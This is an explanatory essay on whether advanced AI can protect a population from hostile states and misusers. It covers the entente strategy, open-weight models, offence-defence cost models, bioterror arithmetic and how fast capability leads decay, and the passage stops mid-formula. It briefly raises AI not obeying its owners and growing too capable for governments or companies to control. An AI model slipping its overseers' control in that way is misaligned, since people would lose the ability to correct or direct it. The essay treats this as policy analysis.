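# Can advanced AI protect a population from hostile states and misuse, and who would control it?

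## The claim, its terms and who makes it

Artificial intelligence can find flaws in software, speed up the search for vaccines, steer drones and read more intelligence reports than any human staff could. The same abilities can help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a pathogen. Some AI developers, investors and military writers therefore make the protective claim that a population will be safer from hostile states, and from people who misuse AI, if its own side has AI at least as capable as the attackers'. Critics answer that AI may help attackers more than defenders, that a lead in AI may not last or may provoke rivals, that the AI may not do what its owners want, and that whoever controls it could use it against the people it is meant to protect.

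### Protection from whom, by what means and for whom

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), listed three kinds of attacker: criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, adds the lone attacker with a grievance. His *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) also separates small attackers from large ones. Someone who wants to seize power has to overcome everybody else, so the main concern is the strongest actors. Someone who only wants to destroy needs a weapon that is easier to use than to stop, so the concern is how many such people exist. Amodei argues that, until now, the people able to release a plague have rarely wanted to, because they tend to have a doctorate in molecular biology, a career and a good deal to lose. If an AI system talked an unskilled person through the work, week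 after week, someone who wanted to release a plague would no longer need that training.

Misuse means the use of AI by a person, group or state to harm others. It includes much ordinary crime. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports steep growth in misuse incidents, particularly cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery. Misuse does not include harm that an AI system does against its users' wishes.

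The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, groups protective measures by whether they help to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it, or adapt so that the next one does less damage. A hospital can resist a cyberattack by asking staff for a second proof of identity at login and looking for weak points before an attacker does. It can absorb an attack by cutting off infected machines while backup systems keep the wards running, and recover by rebuilding its records from offline copies without paying a ransom. Against an engineered disease, companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, health agencies can run early-detection networks and trace contacts, and governments can stockpile vaccines.

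Everything on that list can be done without advanced AI, but AI can help do it faster or on a larger scale, for example by spotting unusual network traffic, sorting malware, rewriting old and vulnerable code, or shortening the search for a drug. Google's AI agent Big Sleep, which searches for unknown software flaws, reportedly stopped attempts to exploit one in 2025.

States can also use deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate or by making the attack unlikely to succeed. Because deterrence works by changing the attacker's calculations, it is more effective against a government than against someone prepared to die.

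Writers describe the people to be protected in different ways. Andreessen writes of "our communities, and our nation", Amodei of democracies. Anthropic argues in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (2026) that the political systems in which companies build the most advanced AI will help to determine "whose security it protects". These phrases involve at least three parties: the company that builds the AI, the government that directs or regulates it, and the residents. Their interests can conflict. Amodei describes a world in which several powers have their own powerful AI and none can overpower the others, yet each represses its own people, who have no such AI to defend themselves.

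### The basic terms

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It can use a computer and the internet as a remote worker does, and it can carry out tasks that take days or weeks, asking for clarification where needed. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, which can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". For protection, the number of copies matters as much as the skill, because a million brilliant analysts might check most of the software a country depends on, while one can help only a single ministry.

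A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Many run only on computers their developers control, which lets the developers watch for abuse and block requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers that training produces, also called parameters) anyone can download. Users can then run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards, and nobody can recall it after release.

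The lead is the time between one side getting a capability and its rivals or misusers getting it. There can be several leads at once. The United States may be ahead of China by one margin, while both are ahead of a criminal with a downloaded model by another. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. A developer can make better use of a lead through restricted access, which means giving a dangerous capability first, or only, to vetted defenders. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. The company released it to selected partners, and Firefox's developers used it to fix security bugs.

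The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by an attacker. If $100,000 of defence cancels $1 million of attack, the balance favours defence; if the defender needs $10 million, it favours attack. Even with a favourable balance, a far weaker side can still lose. In computer security, for example, Amodei thinks that attack and defence may be fairly even, but that a country with the world's most powerful AI could still get through everyone else's defences.

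### Six premises

The protective claim is really a chain of claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject others.

| Premise | What has to be true | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hostile states or misusers will have dangerous AI | Protective AI has little to protect against, and its costs and risks need some other justification |
| Need | Only AI of comparable capability can counter theirs | Cheaper and safer means would do, such as backups, vaccines, police work or treaties |
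| Lead | One's own side can stay ahead for long enough | Attackers get the capability before the defences are ready |
| Conversion | The lead becomes defences that reach people | The laboratory is ahead while the hospital still runs unpatched software |
| Obedience | The AI does what its owners want | The owners have added a danger of their own making |
| Trust | The owners use the AI for the population | People are safer from outsiders and exposed to their own protectors |

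Some of these failures are worse than others. If Threat or Need is false, a country has spent money and taken some risks for nothing. If Lead or Conversion fails, people are about as exposed as they were before, or somewhat more exposed if rivals have hurried to catch up. If Obedience or Trust fails, people could be worse off than if nobody on their side had built the AI.

The premises also affect one another. A longer lead gives a developer time to test its AI before relying on it, which makes Obedience more likely to hold, but it leaves fewer outsiders able to resist the owners, so the argument depends more on Trust. Small doubts about each premise add up too. If each has a 90 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold is about 53 per cent.

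Each premise also has to hold for each attacker separately. Defenders might need comparable AI against a rival's drone fleet but not against a forger. "Long enough" also depends on how much time the defenders need, and updating a web browser is quicker than vaccinating a country.

### Protection by staying ahead

Most of the people who have argued for the protective claim at length have a stake in it. Amodei's company sells frontier models, Andreessen's firm invests in technology, and Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was giving its models away, when he argued that open models would keep people safe. These interests don't show whether their arguments are right. The proponents disagree about whether safety comes from keeping the best AI in the right hands or from giving it to nearly everyone.

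The best-known version of the claim would give a coalition of democracies control of the most powerful AI. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expected AI to improve human health almost by its nature, but saw no strong reason to expect the same for democracy and peace. He reasoned that AI can help both sides in a conflict and that better propaganda and surveillance would especially help autocrats, so democracies would have to gain the advantage by their own efforts. Under what he called the "entente strategy", a coalition would secure its supply chain, build up its AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use the resulting AI to gain military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would at some point do better by accepting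 the same bargain than by competing with a stronger opponent.

The physicist Max Tegmark thinks the strategy is fundamentally flawed, but he reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that it is gaining ground among people in national security, AI safety and technology in the United States and allied countries. Some of them privately use blunter names for it, such as "crush China". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) The military literature includes *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University Press article that calls for a war philosophy with which the "Free World" can win the race to AGI and survive winning it.

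Central to the case for the Need premise is Amodei's response, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, to the objection that a country can defend itself without winning any race. On that view, it can use drones against drones, computer security will improve along with hacking, and people may learn to resist propaganda. Amodei answers that a "country of geniuses" would be constantly improving the attack against each of those defences. A defender with no comparable force could match neither the number nor the quality of the drones, and the attacker would outthink its security engineers. He argues that whether countermeasures work therefore depends on the balance of power in powerful AI. Each generation of AI can also help to design and train the next, so whoever is ahead may pull further ahead and become very hard to catch. He concludes that no authoritarian state should reach that self-reinforcing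 stage first.

Amodei is nearly as doubtful about nuclear weapons as a substitute. Powerful AI might find ways to locate missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A takeover might also proceed through surveillance and propaganda, without a clear moment for a nuclear response. He concedes that none of this may be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to count on that.

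Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already put the argument more starkly in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), singled out his prediction that superintelligence would become the most important US defence project. He uses "superintelligence" to mean something beyond powerful AI, namely billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he uses the Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had had time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no real advantage in numbers, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 on the Iraqi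 side.

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might matter as much as a lead of decades did in the past. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough. He thinks the side in the lead could even disable an opponent's nuclear forces before they were used.

There is less agreement on how the lead should be used. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a margin of two years rather than two months, so that it could use some of that time to slow down at a dangerous moment and make sure it controls the AI. Once China clearly could not win, Washington would offer its adversaries a deal. It would share the peaceful benefits of AI and stay out of their internal affairs, and they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. His model is nuclear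 non-proliferation, backed by American military power.

Amodei also speaks of a buffer that democracies could use to build AI carefully, but he puts more hope in the coalition itself. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, he proposes that its members defend one another, both with AI and against their adversaries' AI. They would pool intelligence and make sure the group as a whole had enough AI-run cyberdefences, drones and manufacturing. Countries that wanted to join would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. Anthropic's *2028*, by contrast, describes a contest with China that has no end point, so the lead has to be maintained year after year.

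*2028*, published in May 2026, gives the most concrete account in these texts of how an advantage would reach ordinary people. Anthropic sketches two versions of 2028. In the first, Washington has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from copying American models by harvesting their answers in bulk. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. Security staff in government and business use them to fix weak points in their networks and make it harder for Chinese state hackers to get in and stay in, and the size of the advantage deters aggression. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese military hackers have gained further access to infrastructure in the United States and most other countries, and the democracies have no security advantage from a technology they developed first. Anthropic supports the contrast by arguing that if a Chinese laboratory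 had built something like Mythos Preview before an American one that spring, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of a tool for finding ways into American systems.

The company also warns that having the most capable model is not enough, because China could come out ahead by deploying slightly weaker AI sooner across its economy and security services. This warning applies the Conversion premise to China.

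A lead over China does not in itself stop a terrorist at home, so the versions of the claim that depend on such a lead rely mainly on keeping dangerous AI away from small attackers. Aschenbrenner would secure the laboratories so that North Korea or Iran could not steal the model weights, and would then have the United States use its position to enforce non-proliferation. Amodei wants developers to train their models to refuse help with biological weapons and to add classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous answers. He thinks legislation should follow, because a company can save money by dropping its classifiers. He also favours research into defences such as air purification and rapid vaccines, but warns that their protection would be limited. A pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for very large populations in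 a very short time. He is more hopeful about computer security, where he thinks that with enough investment defence could keep pace with attacks.

Open-weight models are a problem for all of them. Anthropic complains that Chinese laboratories often release models with dangerous uses as open weights, which lets any state or group obtain them and remove the safeguards.

### Protection by spreading AI widely

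Andreessen and LeCun start from the opposite position. Andreessen readily accepts that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things, but he denies that anyone can prevent this by withholding it. He argues that AI is mathematics and code, already described in free courses and freely available software, and that a government would have to monitor and control every computer to suppress it. He relies instead on two remedies. The first is existing criminal law, which already forbids hacking, theft and terrorism whatever tools the offender uses. The second is AI itself, because the capabilities that make it dangerous also make it useful to the people whose job is to stop offenders. He wants it used in cyberdefence, biological defence and the hunt for terrorists. To counter forged videos, he proposes that people use cryptographic signatures to prove that they and their recordings are genuine.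 He had "no question" that a world full of AI would be much safer than the one he was writing in.

LeCun summed up the idea in a January 2024 TIME interview as "my good AI against your bad AI." He argued that if somebody builds a harmful system, by accident or on purpose, others will have smarter and better ones to take it down, much as societies have police and armies. In his view, openness helps because it speeds up progress, which always keeps malicious users behind. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have in a world of open AI. LeCun answered that Americans can buy guns almost anywhere, yet the police still have a legal monopoly on force. When the interviewer asked, "And that's going well?", LeCun said he thought guns were a much bigger danger to Americans than AI.

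He has since put more weight on the danger of restricting AI. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes a speech at the United Nations in which LeCun called the risks of AI-assisted hacking and bioweapons "very widely overstated" and compared limits on access to limits on the printing press in the fifteenth century. He objects to such limits because he expects people to get more of their information through AI assistants. On the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, he warned that keeping AI under lock and key for security would let a few companies control everything people learn.

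This camp treats the six premises differently. LeCun plays down Threat, while Andreessen accepts it. Lead means the margin of a large, well-meaning majority over a malicious few, rather than one country's margin over another. Trust in any particular owner matters less because there are so many owners. On China, though, Andreessen agrees with the other camp. He calls Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk of all and wants the West to win the race.

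Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about the offence-defence balance, or whether it is easier to attack than to defend. If defence is easy enough, a million well-meaning users can prevent the harm that a hundred malicious ones attempt, and secrecy does more harm than good. But a well-meaning majority gives little protection if one attacker can do damage that no number of defenders can undo in time.

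### The objection from concentration of control

Any protector strong enough to hold off a great power could also be a danger at home. Governments have always needed many people to carry out repression, and some of those people refuse. AI may remove the need for them. The result would be concentration of control, in which a few people can direct decisive AI capabilities without needing others to cooperate. At worst, this would permit an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. The main advocates of an AI lead concede much of this. Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence would give its holders the power to crush dissent, and that anyone would find the temptation hard to resist. Amodei lists democracies with advanced AI second among the actors that worry him, after the Chinese Communist Party, and includes AI companies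 like his own. He argues that people need democracies armed with AI to fight off autocracies, but that these democracies could turn on their own people, as an immune system can attack the body it defends. He writes that his main fear is too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run an army of drones with no one else's help. By June 2026 he was worried that AI would soon be too capable for either governments or companies to have full control of it.

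## Does AI on both sides favour attack or defence?

Suppose a country accepts the Need premise and keeps its AI level with that of everyone who might attack it. Both sides then have much better AI than before, but the improvements need not cancel out. The country becomes safer if AI helps defenders more than attackers, but less safe if AI helps attackers more, even though it has acted on the protective claim.

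### The balance as a cost ratio

The idea of an offence-defence balance comes from the study of war. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis used it to explain the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself frightens its neighbours, who arm in turn. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, because every state then has more to fear from the others and more reason to strike first. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) explains that Jervis meant two things by ease of attack: how far money spent on attacking goes compared with money spent on defending, and how much a side gains by moving first. Most later writers have concentrated on the first of these.

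Scholars of war usually state the cost ratio from the attacker's side. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Under a similar definition by Sean Lynn-Jones, the balance is 3 to 1 if a state must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbour that has spent $1 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this definition relies on a hidden assumption that $6 million would then be just enough to defeat $2 million, which may not be true. For example, a country that can afford to wall off only half its border gets little protection, because an attacker can go around the wall. Spending twice as much would close the gap and give the country far more than twice the protection.

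The balance also depends on the kind of attack and on what is being measured. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn lists several things "offense-defense balance" can mean in cyber conflict alone, including how tempted states are to attack, how much damage they do and how easily they can coerce one another. Lohn doubts that an overall verdict is much use, because the goal is to push the balance towards defence wherever it stands now. That is reasonable advice for a policymaker, but anyone who claims that AI will make people safer is predicting where the balance will end up, and has to do so for each kind of attack.

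Easier attack does not always leave states worse off. In Bressler, Trager and Dafoe's model, from *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence has a large advantage, because keeping the peace then takes few resources. A large advantage for attack makes war likely, but also short and relatively small. States do worst between these extremes, where they need large armies to deter one another and fight large wars when deterrence fails.

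### What happens when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe asked how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. The question about AI is similar, because a better tool for finding software flaws has much the same effect as hiring more people to look for them.

Their software model concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users do not. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it. If the attacker spends *A* units of effort and the defender spends *D*, neither above *N*, the expected number of usable flaws is *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*, which is the number the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender misses.

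| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search a little, they seldom find the same flaws, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds. At first, more searching by both sides gives the attacker more usable flaws. Past the halfway point, the defender has found so many of the flaws that the attacker's extra finds are mostly useless.

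The formula partly supports the Need premise. If the attacker goes from 1 unit to 10 and the defender stays at 1, the attacker ends up with 9 usable flaws. But a defender who reaches 10 is safe from an attacker with 10 units or 1,000. So in this model the defender needs AI good enough to find nearly every flaw, and gains nothing from AI better than that.

The invasion model works in a similar way. An attacker can strike at any of 10 points along a front, and neither side can usefully put more than one unit of force at any point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. The attacker masses its army at a few points, but needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. If both armies have 1 unit, the attacker sends its whole unit to one point, meets a tenth of a unit, loses twice that much, and gets 0.8 through. With 2 or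 3 units each, 1.2 get through. With 5 each, nobody gets through, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker's maximum of one unit is only twice that. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare the Normandy landings, where Allied deception made the German army spread itself over many plausible beaches. With much larger forces on both sides, the Germans could have defended all of those beaches more easily.

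They find that four conditions together are enough to produce this pattern: any point the defender fully covers is safe, enough investment covers every point, lower levels of investment leave gaps the attacker can exploit, and the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting its target, and 10 interceptors are fired at 10 missiles, 2 missiles get through on average. If 100 are fired at 100, 20 get through. A defender with an unlimited supply might in theory fill the sky with interceptors, but they would start to hit one another. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think drones might eventually cover all the airspace around a target, but call this "far from certain".

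### Changing the assumptions

The software result depends on some strong assumptions. The model assumes that the two sides find the same flaws only by chance, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that the number of flaws found rises in proportion to effort until none are left. It also treats everyone who wants to fix the software as a single defender, and counts a flaw as harmless once that defender has found it. Garfinkel and Dafoe checked some of these assumptions and found that diminishing returns to effort do not change the basic pattern. The defender does better if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, which could well happen when both use similar AI.

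Other assumptions matter more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that defenders benefit from the later part of the curve only if they invest in defence. If attackers adopt AI and a small company does not, the attackers gain, whatever the shape of the curve at higher levels of defence.

New flaws are another difficulty. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, modelled organisations whose programmers keep adding flaws as they update their software. If they stopped, AI would eventually empty the pool. As long as they continue, the pool refills, and safety comes to depend on how fast staff can make repairs. Once AI reports more flaws than they can repair, a backlog builds up and they get worse at picking out the dangerous ones. Faghani simulated 260 linked systems with discovery running at eight times its normal speed. In a network with a few heavily connected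 hubs, doubling repair capacity brought a risk index down to 0.66, while weakening the links between systems by 60 per cent brought it only to 0.83. (Faghani's abstract suggests that weakening the links can do more than faster repair in such networks. These figures point the other way.)

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) adds a race between defenders, who must discover a flaw and then patch it, and attackers, who draw in others once they know about it. The average number of break-ins per flaw is finite only if the number of attackers grows at a lower rate than both discovery and patching. In the starting example, the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, while discovery runs at 0.25 and patching, allowing for the queue, at 0.20. Each flaw then leads to an average of 34 break-ins before it is patched. When both sides' AI capability doubles, patching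 rises to 1.20 and discovery to 0.50, but attacker growth rises to 0.55, faster than discovery. The average then becomes infinite, because the few flaws that defenders fail to discover for a very long time attract enormous numbers of attackers.

This result depends on which activities AI speeds up. In the example, attackers still take as long as before to finish a break-in and leave. If they also do this twice as fast, the same formula gives about 7 break-ins per flaw, fewer than at the start, because each attacker has less time to draw in others. In a second version of the model, attackers lose interest in a flaw as it ages, and the average number of break-ins per flaw stays finite.

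*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) considers a defender with many systems to watch. It compares how much one more unit of AI investment helps the attacker with how much it helps the defender, so a ratio below 1 favours defence. Suppose the ratio is 0.5 for a single system. If the defender has a fixed capacity to process warnings and must spread it over 10 systems, the ratio rises to 5. If every warning from one system also improves detection on all the others, the ratio falls back to 0.5, and with half that much sharing it is about 0.9. On these assumptions, pooling warnings could help a defender more than buying better AI. Bono expects organisations to share too little, because each bears the burden of its own contribution while everyone benefits.

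All three 2026 models use illustrative numbers rather than rates measured in real attacks, so they are poor evidence about which side is winning. They do give good reason to think that equal progress by attackers and defenders does not guarantee equal safety.

### What tilts a domain towards attack or defence

Whether AI favours attack or defence depends a lot on whether someone can protect everybody with a single fix. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) compared fields to work out when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and the company that runs a website can protect all its users at once by changing its code. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key to the same system. The only complete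 remedy was to stop using a master key, which every landlord would have had to do separately and at some cost.

For some attacks there is no good fix to distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still has no vaccine. They also mention drone attacks on oil facilities, where defenders can't simply block the drone's path because it can approach many targets from many directions. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), conclude that even a very capable AI model for predicting proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one. This is a difficulty for the Need premise, because in such a field even having better AI than the attacker may not be enough. They add that if AI performance in a field approaches a ceiling, the leader has little advantage left, and safety depends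 on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence.

How quickly a defence reaches people matters most when the harm spreads by itself. A pathogen keeps spreading without further effort from the attacker, whereas a forger has to deceive each company separately. For this reason, Amodei expects rapid vaccines to give only limited protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase that advantage.

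*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports a test of the common claim that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. In "capture the flag" contests, AI agents attacked and defended the same live machines. A defence counted as successful only if it also kept the machine's services running. By that standard, there was no statistically significant difference between the success rates of defence and of initial break-ins. This does not prove that the two are equally easy, and the contests left out the slow approvals and old equipment that delay repairs in a real hospital. The result does suggest that some of the attacker's usual advantage comes from those delays.

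A single success also does much more harm in some kinds of attack than in others. A bank can write off the loss if one attempted fraud in a hundred succeeds, but one release of a sufficiently contagious and lethal pathogen could be a catastrophe even if police had prevented 99 other attempts.

### When many people can attack

AI can change the number of attackers as well as their skill. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as the frequency of attempted attacks multiplied by their chance of success and the damage a successful attack does.

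Suppose 1 million people are capable of a certain attack, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of carrying it out in a given year. The expected number of attacks is one a decade. Now suppose AI gives the capability to 100 million people who are no more malicious than the first million. The expected number rises to 10 a year. To get back to one a decade, defenders have to block 99 per cent of the attacks.

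Sotos (2017) expressed the same reasoning as a formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. If *E* people can each trigger a disaster, and each does so with yearly probability *P*, the chance that nobody has done it after *y* years is (1 − *P*) raised to the power *Ey*. The chance of a disaster reaches one half after about 0.7 / (*E* × *P*) years. With the numbers above, that takes 7 years for 1 million people and less than four weeks for 100 million. To estimate how many people might have dangerous biological skills, Sotos counted those who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. If each had a 1 in 10 million chance per year of triggering a disaster, the chance of one would reach one half after about 39 years. But publishing papers is only a rough sign of being able to make a weapon, and nobody has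 measured the 1 in 10 million probability.

The calculation treats people as independent and alike, but their motives are correlated. A war or a widely reported attack could set off many attempts in the same month, and a defence that copes with 10 attacks spread over a year might not cope with 10 at once. People who newly gain the skill may also be more dangerous than those who already had it. If Amodei is right that trained biologists usually have too much to lose, spreading their skill to people with less to lose raises the yearly probability as well as the number of people, and blocking 99 per cent would no longer be enough. In the extreme case, which Sotos notes, someone learns the skill in order to use it, and the yearly probability for that person is close to 1.

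Other omissions make the example too gloomy. People vary in skill, and someone with a capable AI model still has to produce a working weapon. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* quotes the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, on the "unnerving track record" of terrorists and lone attackers who have attempted biological attacks, mostly with limited success because the work is so complex. Preparation also gives police and AI companies time to notice the attacker, and an arrest prevents that person's later attempts too. But someone who fails unnoticed can learn from the failure and try again.

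Defenders can also limit how many people have the capability. In this example, limiting it to 1 million people has the same effect as blocking 99 per cent of the attacks by 100 million. This is why restricting access is appealing. Nick Bostrom's much more drastic proposals about a "vulnerable world" start from the same idea, but are better discussed with the dangers of control.

### The historical record

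Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the offence-defence balance rarely changes much, even when technology does. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither taken over the internet nor disappeared. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by a factor of about a million without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. Worldwide deaths in war, as a share of population, show no clear long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. Tabarrok tentatively suggests that this is because attackers have to defend themselves too. An invader must hold what it conquers and a hacker needs good security, so a technology that helps only with attack or only with defence shifts the balance less than one might expect.

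Cullen O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, finds this a useful challenge but is not reassured. He argues that deaths in war do not measure the balance, since strong defences can produce long and bloody wars such as the First World War. An average over centuries also hides temporary advantages, and many societies have disappeared because an enemy had one for long enough. And the worst wars have become deadlier. Wars that killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world were unknown before 1600 but happened several times a century afterwards. A commenter on the essay offered a different explanation for this. Early wars could be just as destructive locally, but states have since grown larger and now fight at the same time. Another commenter pointed out that weapons capable of ruining the planet already exist, and that the main defence so far has been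 persuading people not to use them. If so, the world has avoided that ruin partly because few people could order the weapons' use.

Tabarrok's explanation also fits states and criminal gangs, which have something to protect, better than it fits some other attackers. A person who wants to spread a disease and does not expect to survive does not need a defence.

The main reply, though, is that past growth did not give everyone expert skill. Even with cheap computers, attacking a well-protected network still took a capable programmer, and cheap gene sequencing did not give people the skill to grow a virus. Shevlane and Dafoe observed that published research is most useful to attackers who are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it themselves. An AI model that explains or carries out each step brings less skilled people into that group. Bono makes a similar point about cyberattacks,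 which used to require scarce experts to find flaws and write the code to exploit them, and now increasingly require computing power.

The record is therefore most informative about a world in which both sides had to find and train their experts. It is still relevant, because AI also gives expert help to defenders who could never have hired experts, and the predictions of upheaval that Tabarrok criticises often leave these defenders out. For attackers, some early evidence comes from Cosandal and colleagues, who describe a 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a software product. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, achieved the first real break-in within four hours and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. That attacker may well have been an expert already, so the case is better evidence that AI speeds up attacks than that it lets unskilled people carry them out.

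## How long a lead lasts and what it buys

The Lead premise requires one side to stay ahead long enough. Whether it can depends on how fast capabilities spread compared with how fast defenders can put them to use.

### How capabilities spread

The slowest way for a capability to spread is for someone else to train a similar model more cheaply. Pilz, Heim and Brown give two examples of how fast the cost falls in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Costs fall because chips do more calculations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer calculations.

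In their model, falling training costs have two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford a given capability each year. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a more capable model each year. Suppose a model with a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train, and that cost falls tenfold every year. A company with $1 billion has the capability at once, a company with $10 million gets it after two years, and an individual with $10,000 gets it after five. By then, though, $1 billion buys a model that would have cost $100 trillion at the start. The biggest spenders still reach new capabilities first, even as the old ones spread to everybody. In practice, they have also raised their spending faster than others and kept more of their discoveries secret, which widens the gap.

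So a leading developer may be able to use its newest AI against attackers who have last year's. That advantage shrinks when a dangerous capability takes little computing power. AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computation that GPT-3 did. If a specialised biological model of that size turned out to be dangerous, many laboratories could build it, and nobody would have much of a lead.

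Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She thinks society should use it to prepare, because the capability will probably spread eventually. The buffer's length depends on the quickest way to get the capability. In the example above, the buffer against an individual with $10,000 is five years if that person has to train a model from scratch. It is two years if the company with $10 million publishes its model's weights, and it could be over in a day if a thief copies the first company's weights.

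Others can often get a capability sooner through an open-weight release than by waiting for costs to fall. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, which implies that a lead protects only briefly against anyone able to download an open model. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model in the summer of 2026, setting off an argument in Washington. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) says this argument packed a year's unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. However, Anthropic reports that Chinese developers seem to be moving towards keeping their best models to themselves.

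Another route is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This saves much of the research and data collection that went into the original. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. It has a commercial interest in stopping them, but OpenAI and Google have made the same complaint, and a former researcher at the Chinese company ByteDance has called distillation a shortcut that spares laboratories from building their own data pipelines. Distillation still takes a lot of computing power, so a shortage of chips limits it too.

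A laboratory that can't legally buy the best chips can smuggle them or rent time on them abroad. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. When Anthropic wrote in May 2026, US export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule has required licences since 19 November 2026 for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. That rule is too recent to have had much effect on the models available by early December.

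### Turning computing power into months

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how long a lead in computing power should last. "Effective compute" is the amount of computing power a developer has, adjusted for how efficiently its algorithms use it. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much effective compute as the follower, and the follower's grows by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the follower has *g* to the power *t* times what it has now. It reaches the leader's present level when that number equals *R*, which happens after

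*t* = ln *R* / ln *g* years.

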